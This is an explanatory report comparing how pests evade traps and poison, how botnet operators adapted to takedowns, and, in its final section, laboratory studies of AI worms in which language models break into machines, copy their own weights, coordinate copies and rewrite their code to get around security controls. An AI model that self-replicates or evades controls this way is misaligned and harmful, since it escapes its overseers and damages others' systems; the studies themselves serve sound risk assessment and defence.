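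The radio signal disappeared after ten weeks. According to Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005), signs of a rat then appeared on Otata, an island 400 metres away across open water, and DNA from droppings there matched the sample. The team put out fresh tracking cards, smeared peanut butter on tree trunks, hid traps under leaf litter, laid poison and brought in dogs again. The team caught the rat 18 weeks after its release, in a trap baited with fresh penguin meat.

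The 18 weeks somewhat overstate the rat's skill. The team set no traps for almost the first four weeks, and the methods describe only twelve nights of trapping, eight on Motuhoropapa and four on Otata. The rat had been in a trap once and may have learned to be wary of them, but *Review of rat invasion biology* (Russell, Towns and Clout, 2008) gives two other reasons why lone rats are hard to catch. Bait works on dense populations because the rats are hungry, but a lone rat on an island has plenty of other food. Many rats also avoid unfamiliar objects in familiar places. This tendency, called neophobia, can last for days or weeks, and some rats never overcome it. Whatever the explanation, the capture rate for a dense population was a poor guide to the effort needed to catch one rat.

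Later releases suggest that this rat was an extreme case. Russell, Beaven and colleagues (2008), in *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats*, released adult males one at a time on other rat-free islands. They caught only half within two weeks, but the mean time to capture was just under 14 days. They had to change methods to catch some rats. Russell, Clout and Towns (2007), in *Early detection and eradication of invading rats*, report that devices covering a whole island intercepted close to 100% of the rats, but that on larger islands some could evade detection for many months.

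### Possums that remember the bait

The clearest measurements of learning come from brushtail possums in New Zealand, where pest controllers air-drop cereal bait containing the fast-acting poison 1080. A possum that stops eating before swallowing a lethal dose falls ill, recovers, and often avoids the bait afterwards. In *Induced 1080 Bait-Shyness in Captive Brushtail Possums and Implications for Management* (1996), Morgan, Morriss and Hickling gave 131 captive possums a small dose and offered them lethal bait two days later. Most had become bait-shy, and most of a group of survivors were still shy after three months. Ross, Hickling and colleagues (2000) report in *The role of non-toxic prefeed and postfeed in the development and maintenance* that shyness can last at least two years in poisoned populations.

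O'Connor and Matthews (1999), in *1080-induced bait aversions in wild possums*, studied possums from areas with and without earlier poisoning. Between 60% and 80% of those from poisoned areas avoided the cereal bait, compared with 0–20% of the others. After exposure to toxic bait, more than 80% of the inexperienced possums developed an aversion too, so learning can account for the difference. Comparing the two groups would not have been enough to show this, because the poison could have killed the possums that liked cereal and spared those that never did.

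O'Connor and Matthews then varied the bait to find out what 69 of the averse possums were avoiding. Leaving out the poison or the green dye made no difference, but only 42% avoided carrot, compared with 83% for the cereal. The possums had learned to avoid a food, so a defender can put the same poison in a different food.

Nugent, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Dual 1080 bait switching for killing cereal-bait-shy possums*, tested bait switching in a pine plantation with 134 radio-collared possums. Poisoned cereal bait killed 72% of them. Cameras then recorded collared survivors visiting fresh, non-toxic cereal bait 31 times without eating any. Poisoned peanut butter paste later killed 22 of the 24 remaining collared possums within three days.

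If each round of cereal bait killed 72% of the possums still alive, three rounds would leave about 2% of the original population. If survivors never touched cereal again, three rounds would leave 28%, the same as one. The actual figure was probably closer to 28%. Predator Free NZ's *Dual 1080 bait switch solves bait-shy possum issues* describes an earlier trial in which a second round of slightly altered cereal bait killed bait-shy rats, but signs of possum activity increased.

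Traps can have the same effect. Predator Free NZ's *How a wildlife sanctuary accidentally trained rats to avoid traps* describes staff who were catching fewer rats than before. They eventually blamed mouse traps baited with peanut butter, which hit rats on the nose without killing them. The account is an anecdote and gives no count of how many rats had become wary, but researchers have known of such wariness for decades. In *The reactions of common rats to four types of live-capture trap*, Taylor, Hammond and Quy (1974) studied a species in which some individuals strongly tend to avoid traps after one capture, while others may avoid them from the start.

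### Pigs under hunting

Animals can also respond to control by moving, but the evidence on feral pigs is mixed. Bengsen, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Aerial shooting is unlikely to cause dispersal or consistent changes*, tracked 71 pigs through nine helicopter shoots at five Australian sites. Only one pig left the target area. In one operation, females increased the average distance they moved per hour by 39% and males reduced theirs by 33%. In others, the changes went the opposite way or did not occur. All the sites had a history of helicopter shooting, so few of the pigs were new to it, and the study can't show how they reacted the first time.

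Pigs can become harder to find without leaving the area. Smith, Conner and colleagues, in *Wild Pig Behavioral Response to Aerial Gunning in Southwest Georgia, U.S.A*, used camera traps before, during and after daytime shooting from helicopters. Cameras in closed-canopy forest detected pigs more often during and after the shooting than before it, which suggests the pigs had moved under cover. A shooter in a helicopter would then see fewer pigs even if none had died.

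The method of control also seems to matter. *Wildlife movement and contact responses to intensive culling*, a 2025 preprint, followed 122 collared pigs. They travelled farther during and after trapping, and met more other pigs while trapping was under way. After poisoning, home ranges shifted and shrank. In a cull meant to stop a disease, extra contacts raise the transmission rate b while the cull removes hosts.

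Some studies of ground hunting have found that pigs become less active by day. Bengsen and colleagues saw no large shift of this kind, and suggest that ground hunters are easier to avoid because they hunt in predictable places and seasons, whereas helicopters arrive without warning. This explanation would fit the advantage of random timing in FlipIt, but none of these studies varied predictability on its own.

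### When falling catches look like falling numbers

Trappers can't count the animals on an island directly, so they may estimate the number from how quickly their catches fall. Suppose there are N animals, each with the same chance p of capture in every round. The first round catches c1 = p·N and the second catches c2 = p·(N − c1). Solving for N gives

N = c1²/(c1 − c2)

In this illustration, trappers catch 100 rats in the first round and 20 in the second, with equal effort. The formula gives an initial population of N = 10,000/80 = 125. Having caught 120, the trappers conclude that five are left. But at least three different sets of conditions on the island would produce the same catches.

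| Rats on the island at the start | Left after two rounds | Expected third catch |
|---|---|---|
| 125, each with an 80% chance of capture in every round | 5 | 4 |
| 200, with a 50% chance in the first round and 20% afterwards, because survivors have become wary | 80 | 16 |
| 125 with an 80% chance, plus 75 that never enter traps | 80 | 4 |

On the first island, two more rounds should leave well under one rat on average. Getting that low on the second would take about twenty. If the trappers stop after two rounds and rats triple their numbers each year while scarce, 80 survivors will be back to 200 within a year, whereas five would need more than three years.

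A third round of trapping would expose the mistake on the second island, unless the rats had become even warier. If their chance of capture had fallen to 5%, the round would catch four rats, as expected if only five were left. On the third island, more trapping would never reveal the 75 rats that avoid traps. The trappers need another method that works on those rats, even if it only detects them.

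Something like this has happened with possums. As early as the 1990s, trap-based measures showed 100% reductions in possum numbers after 1080 operations, but when Nugent and colleagues wrote in 2020, no such operation had been reported to eliminate possums from a large area. One 2016 operation killed 99.6% of 243 collared possums, and two years later staff still detected possums in three of the four areas they monitored intensively.

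*Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* points out that standard snap-traps are too weak to hold large rats, so catches can underestimate their numbers even if the rats haven't learned to avoid traps.

### How eradication programmes respond

The most common advice is to use several methods together. On the five-hectare island of Moturemu, wax tags with peanut butter revealed rats that had evaded trapping. *Ship rat Rattus rattus eradication by trapping and poison-baiting on Goat Island* (MacKay and Russell, 2005) describes a campaign that followed trapping with 49 poison bait stations to check whether any rats were left. In a possum trial at the Bioeconomy Science Institute (2026), researchers laid Oreo cookies in and around a trap and caught 15 possums in 20 days. The last possum ate the cookies outside the trap but would not put its head in. The researchers added a more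 open trap and caught it two nights later.

A second control method helps more when it works on animals that avoid the first. *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control*, a 2024 modelling study, found that adding a second lure can substantially reduce the number of survivors if it attracts different animals from the first. According to the study, there are almost no data on whether real lures attract different animals.

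More devices of the same kind may even make control less effective. Russell and colleagues warn in their review that saturating an area with devices can provoke neophobia, and they recommend one or two per hectare, installed before any rat arrives. The grid on Motuhoropapa had 15 stations in half a hectare, which may partly explain why it failed.

Programmes also try to avoid teaching surviving animals to refuse bait, which is a particular risk with weak doses. *Rabbit control can induce toxic bait aversion in other pest species* (1998) reports that carrot bait meant for rabbits left an estimated 75% of the local possums alive, and many of these then avoided carrot. Programmes can reduce this risk by feeding animals harmless bait first, so that they trust it and eat more when the poison is added. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, a low dose made 97% of possums shy of the bait without this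 prior feeding and only 22% with it. Harmless bait given after the poisoning did much less to overcome the shyness.

Hunters can find survivors that ignore bait by releasing a tracked "Judas" animal, which seeks out others of its kind and leads the hunters to them. This was still only a proposal for rats when Russell and colleagues reviewed the field in 2008. In a related test, traps with caged laboratory rats as lures did worse than traps without them, but the lures were Norway rats and the target was a different species.

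Deciding when to stop trapping or poisoning is even harder. Poison was used in 14 responses to rats arriving on New Zealand islands, but it produced a dead rat in only 5. Another 5 count as successes if it is enough that nobody saw any further sign of rats. Across traps and poison, ten responses were successes only by this weaker standard, and rats were back on two of those islands within three years. New rats could have swum there, but the review suggests that the original rats had evaded detection.

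Managers can instead calculate the probability of absence from surveys that detect no animals. This requires a detection probability for each device, which *Detection parameters for managing invasive rats in urban environments* aimed to measure with radio-collared rats in two Wellington suburbs. However, the researchers had to catch each rat in a cage trap before they could collar it, so the study left out rats that never enter a trap. Most of the collar studies above have the same limitation. Detection estimates from such studies are therefore likely to be too high for the last survivors.

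### Where the animals' defences end

None of these animals prepared for a control method before encountering it. Possums that refused cereal mostly ate the peanut butter paste, although it contained the same poison. There is also little sign that the animals coordinated. Staff at the sanctuary with the mouse traps thought that rats had taught their young to avoid traps and peanut butter, but they inferred this from falling catches. In the captive experiments, possums became shy of bait after eating a dose themselves.

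Many campaigns succeed despite wary survivors. By 2007, programmes had cleared rats from islands as large as 11,330 hectares, and New Zealand's responses had stopped 85% of recorded rat incursions, though that figure includes cases where no carcass was found. In 2001, a baiting campaign removed a very dense rat population from Campbell Island in four weeks. A failure can also be reversed. National Geographic reports that rats turned up on Australia's Lord Howe Island in 2021, two years after the main campaign. Staff caught about 100 and have detected none since.

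The choice of poison explains much of this. Most rat baits now contain anticoagulants, which can kill after one dose but take time to cause symptoms, so a rat has little chance to connect the illness with the food and learn to avoid it. *Use of brodifacoum baits in relation to the development and mitigation* (2001) tested brodifacoum, one of these anticoagulants, on possums. Low doses caused no bait shyness, and possums that were already shy of 1080 bait were all eating the brodifacoum bait by the second night. New Zealand doesn't allow brodifacoum for possums on public conservation land, because its residues persist in other animals.

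## Records of worms and botnets whose operators fought back

A copy of most computer worms can't learn from a failed attempt to remove it, and it usually does the same thing until somebody cleans the machine. But the people who release a worm can track its progress, read what defenders publish and send out a new version. Researchers have closely followed several contests between operators and defenders, often because infected machines contacted networks or servers that the researchers were monitoring.

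### Code Red and the two-factor model

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001, about two weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The first version spread slowly because a programming error made every copy try the same list of addresses. A corrected version appeared a week later, on 19 July. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours, with about 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The worm stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to.

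Stuart Staniford and colleagues soon fitted the simplest epidemic curve to the outbreak. If a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and k is a constant, then

da/dt = k·a·(1 − a)

This model assumes that infected machines never recover. Its curve matched the first part of the outbreak well and implied that Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable server online by 7 p.m. Greenwich time. But from 8 p.m. until midnight, the number of attempted infections kept falling, which can't happen if infected machines stay infected and go on attacking others.

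Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained the fall with a "two-factor" model. The first factor is human countermeasures. People cleaned or disconnected infected machines, and they also patched machines that the worm had not yet reached. The second is congestion, since the worm's own traffic overloaded some routers and slowed its spread. The equations are

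dS/dt = −β·S·I − dQ/dt

dR/dt = γ·I

dQ/dt = μ·S·(I + R)

β = β0·(1 − I/N)^η

S is the number of susceptible machines, I the number that are infectious, R the number removed after being infected, and Q the number protected before the worm reached them. N is the total. In the third equation, people protect their machines faster as more machines are infected. In the fourth, the transmission rate β falls as infections rise. With η = 3, the value Zou and colleagues used, β has fallen by about two thirds when 30% of machines are infectious.

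This model reproduces the decline in the evening and puts the infected share at 7 p.m. at about 60%, well short of saturation. The evidence for human countermeasures is good, since more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had become inactive before midnight. The evidence for congestion is weaker, because it comes largely from reports of router trouble. The parameters were also chosen to match the observed curve, so the 60% is only an estimate. Still, the simple curve predicted too many infections, as did the COVID-19 models that left out people's caution.

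Zou and colleagues acknowledged that no model of this type can predict when a worm will stop or restart on its author's instructions. Code Red became active again on 1 August, as programmed, and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The number was probably lower than in July because many owners had since installed the patch. Apart from the correction of a programming error in the worm, all the adaptation came from the defenders.

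### Conficker's successive versions

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited, and linked the machines it infected into a botnet. Each day, every copy calculated the same list of 250 domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The operators needed to register only one of these domains to reach the botnet, but defenders had to register or block all 250 every day to cut them off.

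An alliance of software companies, domain registries and researchers, later called the Conficker Working Group, began working against the Conficker worm in early 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security drawing on interviews with 15 members of the alliance, describes how the worm changed.

| Version | First seen | Main changes |
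|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Original version, with 250 domains a day |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Also spread on USB drives; disabled popular antivirus programs; no longer needed an outside file that defenders had made unavailable |
| B++ | Mid-February 2009 | Could receive updates without using the domains |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 domains a day; copies could update one another directly |
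| E | 7 April 2009 | Installed spam software and fake antivirus software on machines that had version C |

Version C would start using its longer list on 1 April, which gave the defenders less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries. They blocked most of the domains. Some defenders suspected that the long list was a diversion meant to use up their time, and that the real danger was the direct connection between copies, which made the domains less necessary.

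The Working Group considered its greatest success to be keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet, and it did so for most of the infected machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the defenders made small mistakes twice in March, which the operators used to move part of the botnet to version C. The Rendon Group puts that part at nearly a million computers. In April these machines began displaying offers of fake antivirus software for $50 to $100.

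Conficker's operators may also have held back. The Rendon Group notes that the author didn't seem to have tried very hard to use the botnet, and suggests that the publicity may have deterred them. This weakens Conficker as evidence that blocking would work against operators determined to keep control.

Version C, the most heavily adapted, was also the least successful as an infection. It fell from more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while versions A and B, which the operators could no longer reach, held steady at somewhere between 5 and 13 million computers. Version C's changes helped the operators keep machines they already had, but the study lists no way for it to infect new ones by itself, which would explain the difference.

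### Six years of cleaning up

The Working Group considered those millions of remaining infections its greatest failure. Asghari and colleagues measured how quickly the infections disappeared in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014, using the defenders' servers, which recorded infected machines' attempts to reach the blocked domains. The operators had lost control of the botnet early and given up on it, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people associated with the fake antivirus scheme. The decline therefore mostly reflects the efforts of defenders and the replacement of old machines.

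Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in many countries. After that, the median country's count fell by 37% a year, with rates in different countries ranging from about 23% to more than 50%. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. If the count kept falling by 37% a year, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Asghari and colleagues first tried epidemic models but gave them up. The SIR model fitted reasonably well, but it assumes that a cleaned machine can't be infected again, and reinfection was a major problem for some companies. For some countries, different combinations of parameters fitted the data equally well, so the researchers couldn't use the parameters to compare policies. They instead described each country's curve as logistic growth followed by a constant percentage decline. This fitted very well everywhere, but it only describes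 what happened, so it gives no reason to expect the same decline under a different policy.

Several countries with national programmes to notify and help the owners of infected machines did no better against Conficker than other countries. One possible reason is that internet providers saw little point in cleaning up a botnet that nobody controlled, much as people in the behavioural models relax when deaths fall. Leaving the infections in place would be a mistake, because a machine that still has Conficker is likely to be open to other attacks. About 15% of the internet addresses that Asghari and colleagues saw infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% when they compared addresses day by day, which reduces errors from machines changing address.

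### WannaCry and its accidental switch

WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries in May 2017. It encrypted their files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to restore them. Before attacking, each copy tried to contact an unregistered domain and stopped if it got a reply. On 12 May, two British researchers registered the domain, and new copies stopped almost everywhere. Halstead and Righetti (2026) say in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that this halted the attack after seven hours.

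One of the two researchers, Marcus Hutchins, had started that morning by checking the spread of a different botnet, Emotet, according to MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). The discovery was less accidental than that title suggests. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers routinely register domains that malware tries to contact, so someone was bound to register this one, although the effect of registering it was lucky.

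Nobody outside the group behind WannaCry knows why it contained this switch. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie thinks it was probably a check for the sandboxes in which defenders test programs. Some sandboxes answer every request a program makes, so a reply from an unregistered domain would suggest that the worm was being tested. If Mackenzie is right, defenders could turn the worm off because its makers had tried to hide it from them.

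The copies already in circulation could not change in response, which makes the original WannaCry a fixed replicator. But anyone could edit the program and release it again. On 14 May, someone uploaded to a public malware database an altered copy that ignored the switch. A day later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported another sample that used a different domain. Check Point's researchers had just registered that domain, with the same effect.

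Mackenzie later analysed 5.1 million attempted infections that Sophos, a security company, had blocked in the last three months of 2018. Only 40 came from the original program, and the rest came from more than 12,000 variants. All 2,725 variants that Mackenzie could obtain had some way around the switch, but the part that encrypts files was corrupt in every one. The most common variant was identical to the copy from 14 May, and the type of editing suggests that WannaCry's creators did not make the changes.

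These variants probably lasted longer because their encryption was broken, since an owner whose files still open has little reason to look for a worm. The low visible harm seems to have been accidental here, though an operator might aim for it on purpose. The broken variants also gave their hosts some protection, because a working copy of WannaCry skips a machine that is already infected.

The original WannaCry never disappeared. Jamie Hankins, the other researcher who registered the kill-switch domain, estimated that the switch still prevented about 60 million activations in June 2019. Containing the original worm has therefore depended for years on somebody keeping that one domain online.

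### Takedowns that failed and takedowns that held

A takedown is a coordinated operation to disable a botnet or worm by seizing or blocking something it depends on. One early attempt, against the spam botnet Srizbi in late 2008, failed because the defenders ran short of money. After authorities had taken down Srizbi's control servers, the security company FireEye registered the domains that infected machines would try next. It did this for about two weeks, after which the operators regained control, apparently without needing to change anything.

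Emotet's operators faced a much stronger effort. They spread their program through infected email attachments and sold access to the infected machines to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries seized control of Emotet's several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers, as Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes. Ukrainian police identified two participants, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). On 25 April, police used the seized servers to uninstall Emotet from the infected computers without any action by their owners, whereas the Conficker Working Group had depended on millions of owners to clean their own machines.

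Emotet still came back in mid-November. Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) reports no new Emotet activity between the takedown and the return, apart from leftover emails in the first few weeks. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on machines it already controlled. The two groups had worked together this way before. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attributed the return largely to the operators of Conti, a ransomware group that wanted to resume its partnership with Emotet.

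Emotet took almost ten months to come back online after its takedown, and longer to grow. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) found few infected machines until mid-January 2022. It counted about 130,000 between the return and early March, or about 8% of the more than 1.6 million devices infected before the takedown, though that earlier total had accumulated over several years rather than less than four months. The operators had also changed the program's encryption and how it collects information about its hosts. The number of active machines then dropped sharply to 2,855 before rising to 6,435, so it was unclear in March whether the recovery would last.

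TrickBot survived a takedown in 2020. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries after that operation. By March 2022, TrickBot's operators had shut down their own attack infrastructure, according to The Hacker News (2022).

The takedown of the original WannaCry held. Conficker's held for most infected machines, but not for the nearly one million that its operators moved to version C. In both cases, millions of attempted contacts continued for years, and defenders had to keep the domains out of the operators' hands throughout. Neither case proves that the defence was unbeatable, because Conficker's operators abandoned their botnet and there is little sign that WannaCry's operators tried to recover theirs.

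### A botnet that outlived its operators

Mozi shows how long a worm can last with nobody in charge. It appeared in 2019 and infected routers, video recorders and other household devices. Infected devices passed the program and its instructions to each other, so there was no central server to seize. In late 2023, an update sent to the devices shut Mozi down. Its creators or the Chinese authorities may have sent it.

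The update worked only in part. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, two years after the update. Earlier studies found about 17,000 a day in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. During ten months of monitoring, the researchers saw no new instructions and no new versions of the program, and the most recent flaw it exploits dates from 2022. They conclude that nobody is developing it any more, though the original operators might be able to revive it.

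Half of Mozi's infections last less than 10.5 hours, and the average is about two days. The number of infected devices still stays roughly constant, so Mozi must infect several thousand devices a day to replace the ones it loses. The constant total is very close to the steady level that the SIS model predicts. The model's assumption of fixed rates works well here because no one is left to change them.

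The exceptions to this stability came from changes in the hosts. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old, vulnerable devices had come online there. To forecast Mozi's future, one would mainly need to predict how many such devices people will keep using.

Mozi's structure makes it hard to take down, but it has some weak points. Only 83 devices stayed active throughout the period when researchers mapped the network, yet 71% of the others had at least one of them in their contact lists. Removing these devices might break up much of the network. An active botnet that the researchers tracked for comparison distributed its program from seven servers, whereas Mozi used almost 166,000 devices. Having a few servers under their control helps operators change their program quickly, but police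 look for those servers. Conficker C's operators tried to avoid this trade-off by connecting copies directly, so that new versions could pass from one to another.

### The pace of human adaptation

The operators in these cases adapted in steps, and the time between a countermeasure and the response varied widely.

| Countermeasure | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's switch activated, May 2017 | Altered copy without the switch, probably by outsiders | 2 days |
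| Srizbi's servers shut down, late 2008 | Operators regained control | More than 2 weeks |
| Conficker Working Group formed, January 2009 | Versions B++ and C | About 3 to 5 weeks |
| Emotet taken down, January 2021 | Return with changed code | Almost 10 months |

A model with fixed rates can still be useful between steps, when the defender has to finish the clean-up before the next one. Suppose a takedown cuts the operators off from a million infected machines, and infections then fall by 5% a day, as they did in the first section's illustration once testing began. If the operators return after two weeks, they will find about half of the machines still infected, but after ten months they will find practically none. If the machines recover only as fast as Conficker's did in the median country, 98% will still be infected after two weeks and more than two thirds after ten months.

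Emotet shows that speed alone isn't enough. Police removed the program from the infected machines months before it returned, so by the usual definition they had nearly eradicated it. But the operators still had the code, the skills to change it and partners who would spread it. The operators of such a replicator are a reservoir that no search of infected machines can find. Identifying two of Emotet's operators did not prevent its return. Arrests and lost interest can remove this reservoir, but defenders can plan only the arrests, and in Conficker's case those came after the operators had already left.

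The delays in the table are a rough guide at best. Researchers tend to study botnets that are large or that make a dramatic return, so operators who gave up immediately are probably underrepresented. Operators who adapted before anyone acted against them are hard to count. It is also unclear how much of each delay operators spent writing and testing new code. Emotet's operators may have spent most of their ten months waiting for the police to lose interest, in which case they could have come back much sooner.

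## Laboratory tests of AI worms

Botnet operators can take months to respond to a countermeasure because people have to write and release the new code. An AI worm could change its methods without waiting for a human. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested whether language models can copy themselves from machine to machine. The teams learned a lot about how such worms attack computers but much less about how the worms would respond to defenders.

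The earliest tests examined the skills one at a time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) created RepliBench for the UK AI Security Institute. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover how to obtain resources, steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), set up a copy on a new computer and keep it running. Five leading models succeeded at many of the components, but Black and colleagues concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. Success within ten tries is relevant because a worm with many copies gets many tries.

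A team at Fudan University tested the whole copying process in 2025. Air and colleagues report that a model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts. The team had given the model direct access to the target, so it didn't need to break in.

### A week on an isolated network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (June 2026), describes a worm that does break into machines. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). It is designed so that a copy on a captured machine with a GPU can run the model there, while copies on machines without a GPU send their queries to a machine that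 has one.

Each of the 15 runs started from a single infected machine and lasted seven days, with no human involvement. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and launched working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Chains of copies were up to seven generations long. The table covers all the attacks in the 15 runs.

| Stage | Attempts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
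| Attacked a machine | 954 | |
| Found the right flaw | 785 | 82% |
| Gained full control | 346 | 44% |
| Launched a copy | 306 | 88% |

The 44% success rate that Guan and colleagues give covers only attempts that had already found the flaw, although they present it as the rate over all attempts. Of all 954 attempts, 36% gained control of the machine and 32% produced a new copy.

In about two thirds of the cases where the worm found the right flaw but failed to get in, it had chosen a suitable method but made a mistake in writing the attack code. A model that writes better code would probably fail less often. The worm also made up for its failed attacks because other copies kept trying the same machines.

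The copies also coordinated by reserving targets, so that no two would attack the same machine, and by sharing the passwords they found. This violates the standard models' assumption that contacts are independent.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read public information about these flaws while running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching the flaw that WannaCry used protected a machine from it, but an AI worm may find another way in.

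Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around security controls on a machine, although nobody had instructed it to improve itself. In the first section's terms, it can respond to obstacles and coordinate. The experiment did not test whether it could anticipate a defender.

### Why the curve was a straight line

The average number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line at first, then more slowly. It reached half the network after about five days.

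In the SIR and SIS models, early growth is exponential because every infected host produces new infections at the same rate. Suppose an SIS-type curve starts with one infected machine out of 33 and reaches half the network after five days. Infections double about once a day at first, reaching about 5 machines after two and a half days and 26 after seven. A straight line to the same halfway point would pass through about 9 machines after two and a half days. The real worm had reached only about 20 after seven. The worm therefore spread faster than the model predicts at the start and more slowly at the end.

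A straight line means that the network loses the same number of machines each day, here about three, however many copies are running. The rate per copy therefore falls as the worm grows, from about one machine a day with three copies to about one every five days with sixteen.

There are several possible reasons for this:

- The easiest machines fell first. Guan and colleagues explain the later slowdown partly by the difficult machines that remained, and the same effect may have begun earlier.
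- The copies may have had to wait for the language model. Each target required hundreds of calls to it, and in the main experiments all copies used a shared pool of GPUs instead of the ones they captured. A fixed pool can limit the number of attacks per day, although Guan and colleagues think that the pool may have made the worm faster than it would otherwise have been.
- The curve is an average of 15 runs. If individual runs take off at different times, their average looks straighter than any of them.

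The straight line may not hold in a larger network. If growth was linear because the worm ran out of easy machines, it could be exponential where there are many more of them. If computing power was the limit, growth would depend on how many GPUs the worm captured. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up the model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts, so it can add to its own computing power. A network of 33 machines leaves room for only about five doublings, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

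### Carrying the model along

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed models to break into a web server with one planted flaw, copy their own weights there and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. A larger Qwen model refused in 77 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, though it copied a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36.

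Copies could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. But such chains were unreliable. When Air and colleagues tested the larger Qwen model one step at a time, it succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals.

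These percentages are chances per target, so they don't give a reproduction number directly. As an illustration, for the worm to grow, a copy with a 33% chance per target has to try more than three suitable targets before someone removes it, and a copy with a 6% chance has to try about 17. Air and colleagues gave the model each target's address, but they think that outside the laboratory the main bottleneck would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs.

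### Spreading to cheap devices

A worm that could run on household devices would have far more potential hosts. Zhou and Freeman (2026) explored this possibility at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Their experiments tested separate parts of the problem.

Researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes to test whether cheap hardware could run a capable model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, puts the price of each box at about $55. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

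The test closest to a real outbreak used eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the devices, copy a small model to each and start it. It reached all eight in four of five trials. *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese article about the study by 量子位, reports that it reached seven in the fifth. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not the whole sequence.

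The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two ways in which this test was easier than a real outbreak. First, the devices had an entry point that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound. Second, the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the spread of a different model from a separate server. A defender could have stopped the worm by disabling that server. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

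When small models left notes for their successors, their success rate at setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. The possums in the bait experiments became wary only after eating the poison themselves, whereas copies that inherit notes can avoid a mistake without having made it. A defender may therefore be unable to surprise each copy with the same method.

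### How fast cleaning has to be

Zhou and Freeman say that such a worm may be slow, with a doubling time of days. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles every three days when nobody removes it. Its growth rate is then (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23 per day. If defenders clean infected devices at a constant rate g, the growth rate falls to 0.23 − g, so the worm declines once g is greater than 0.23. Defenders therefore have to clean devices within about 4.3 days (1/0.23) of infection on average. In general, the average cleaning time has to be less than 1.44 times the doubling time.

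| Doubling time without cleaning | Average time to cleaning must be under |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 days |
| 3 days | 4.3 days |
| 7 days | 10.1 days |

Infections fall slowly if a defender only just meets the limit. The number of infected devices takes more than a month to halve if cleaning takes four days on average, compared with about a week if it takes three.

Whether defenders can clean this fast depends on the device. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which is far too slow to stop a worm that doubles every three days. Conficker infections disappeared even more slowly, over years. But Mozi's infections of household devices last only about two days on average. If an AI worm lost its hosts that quickly, it would die out without special effort by defenders, unless the three-day doubling time already accounts for such losses.

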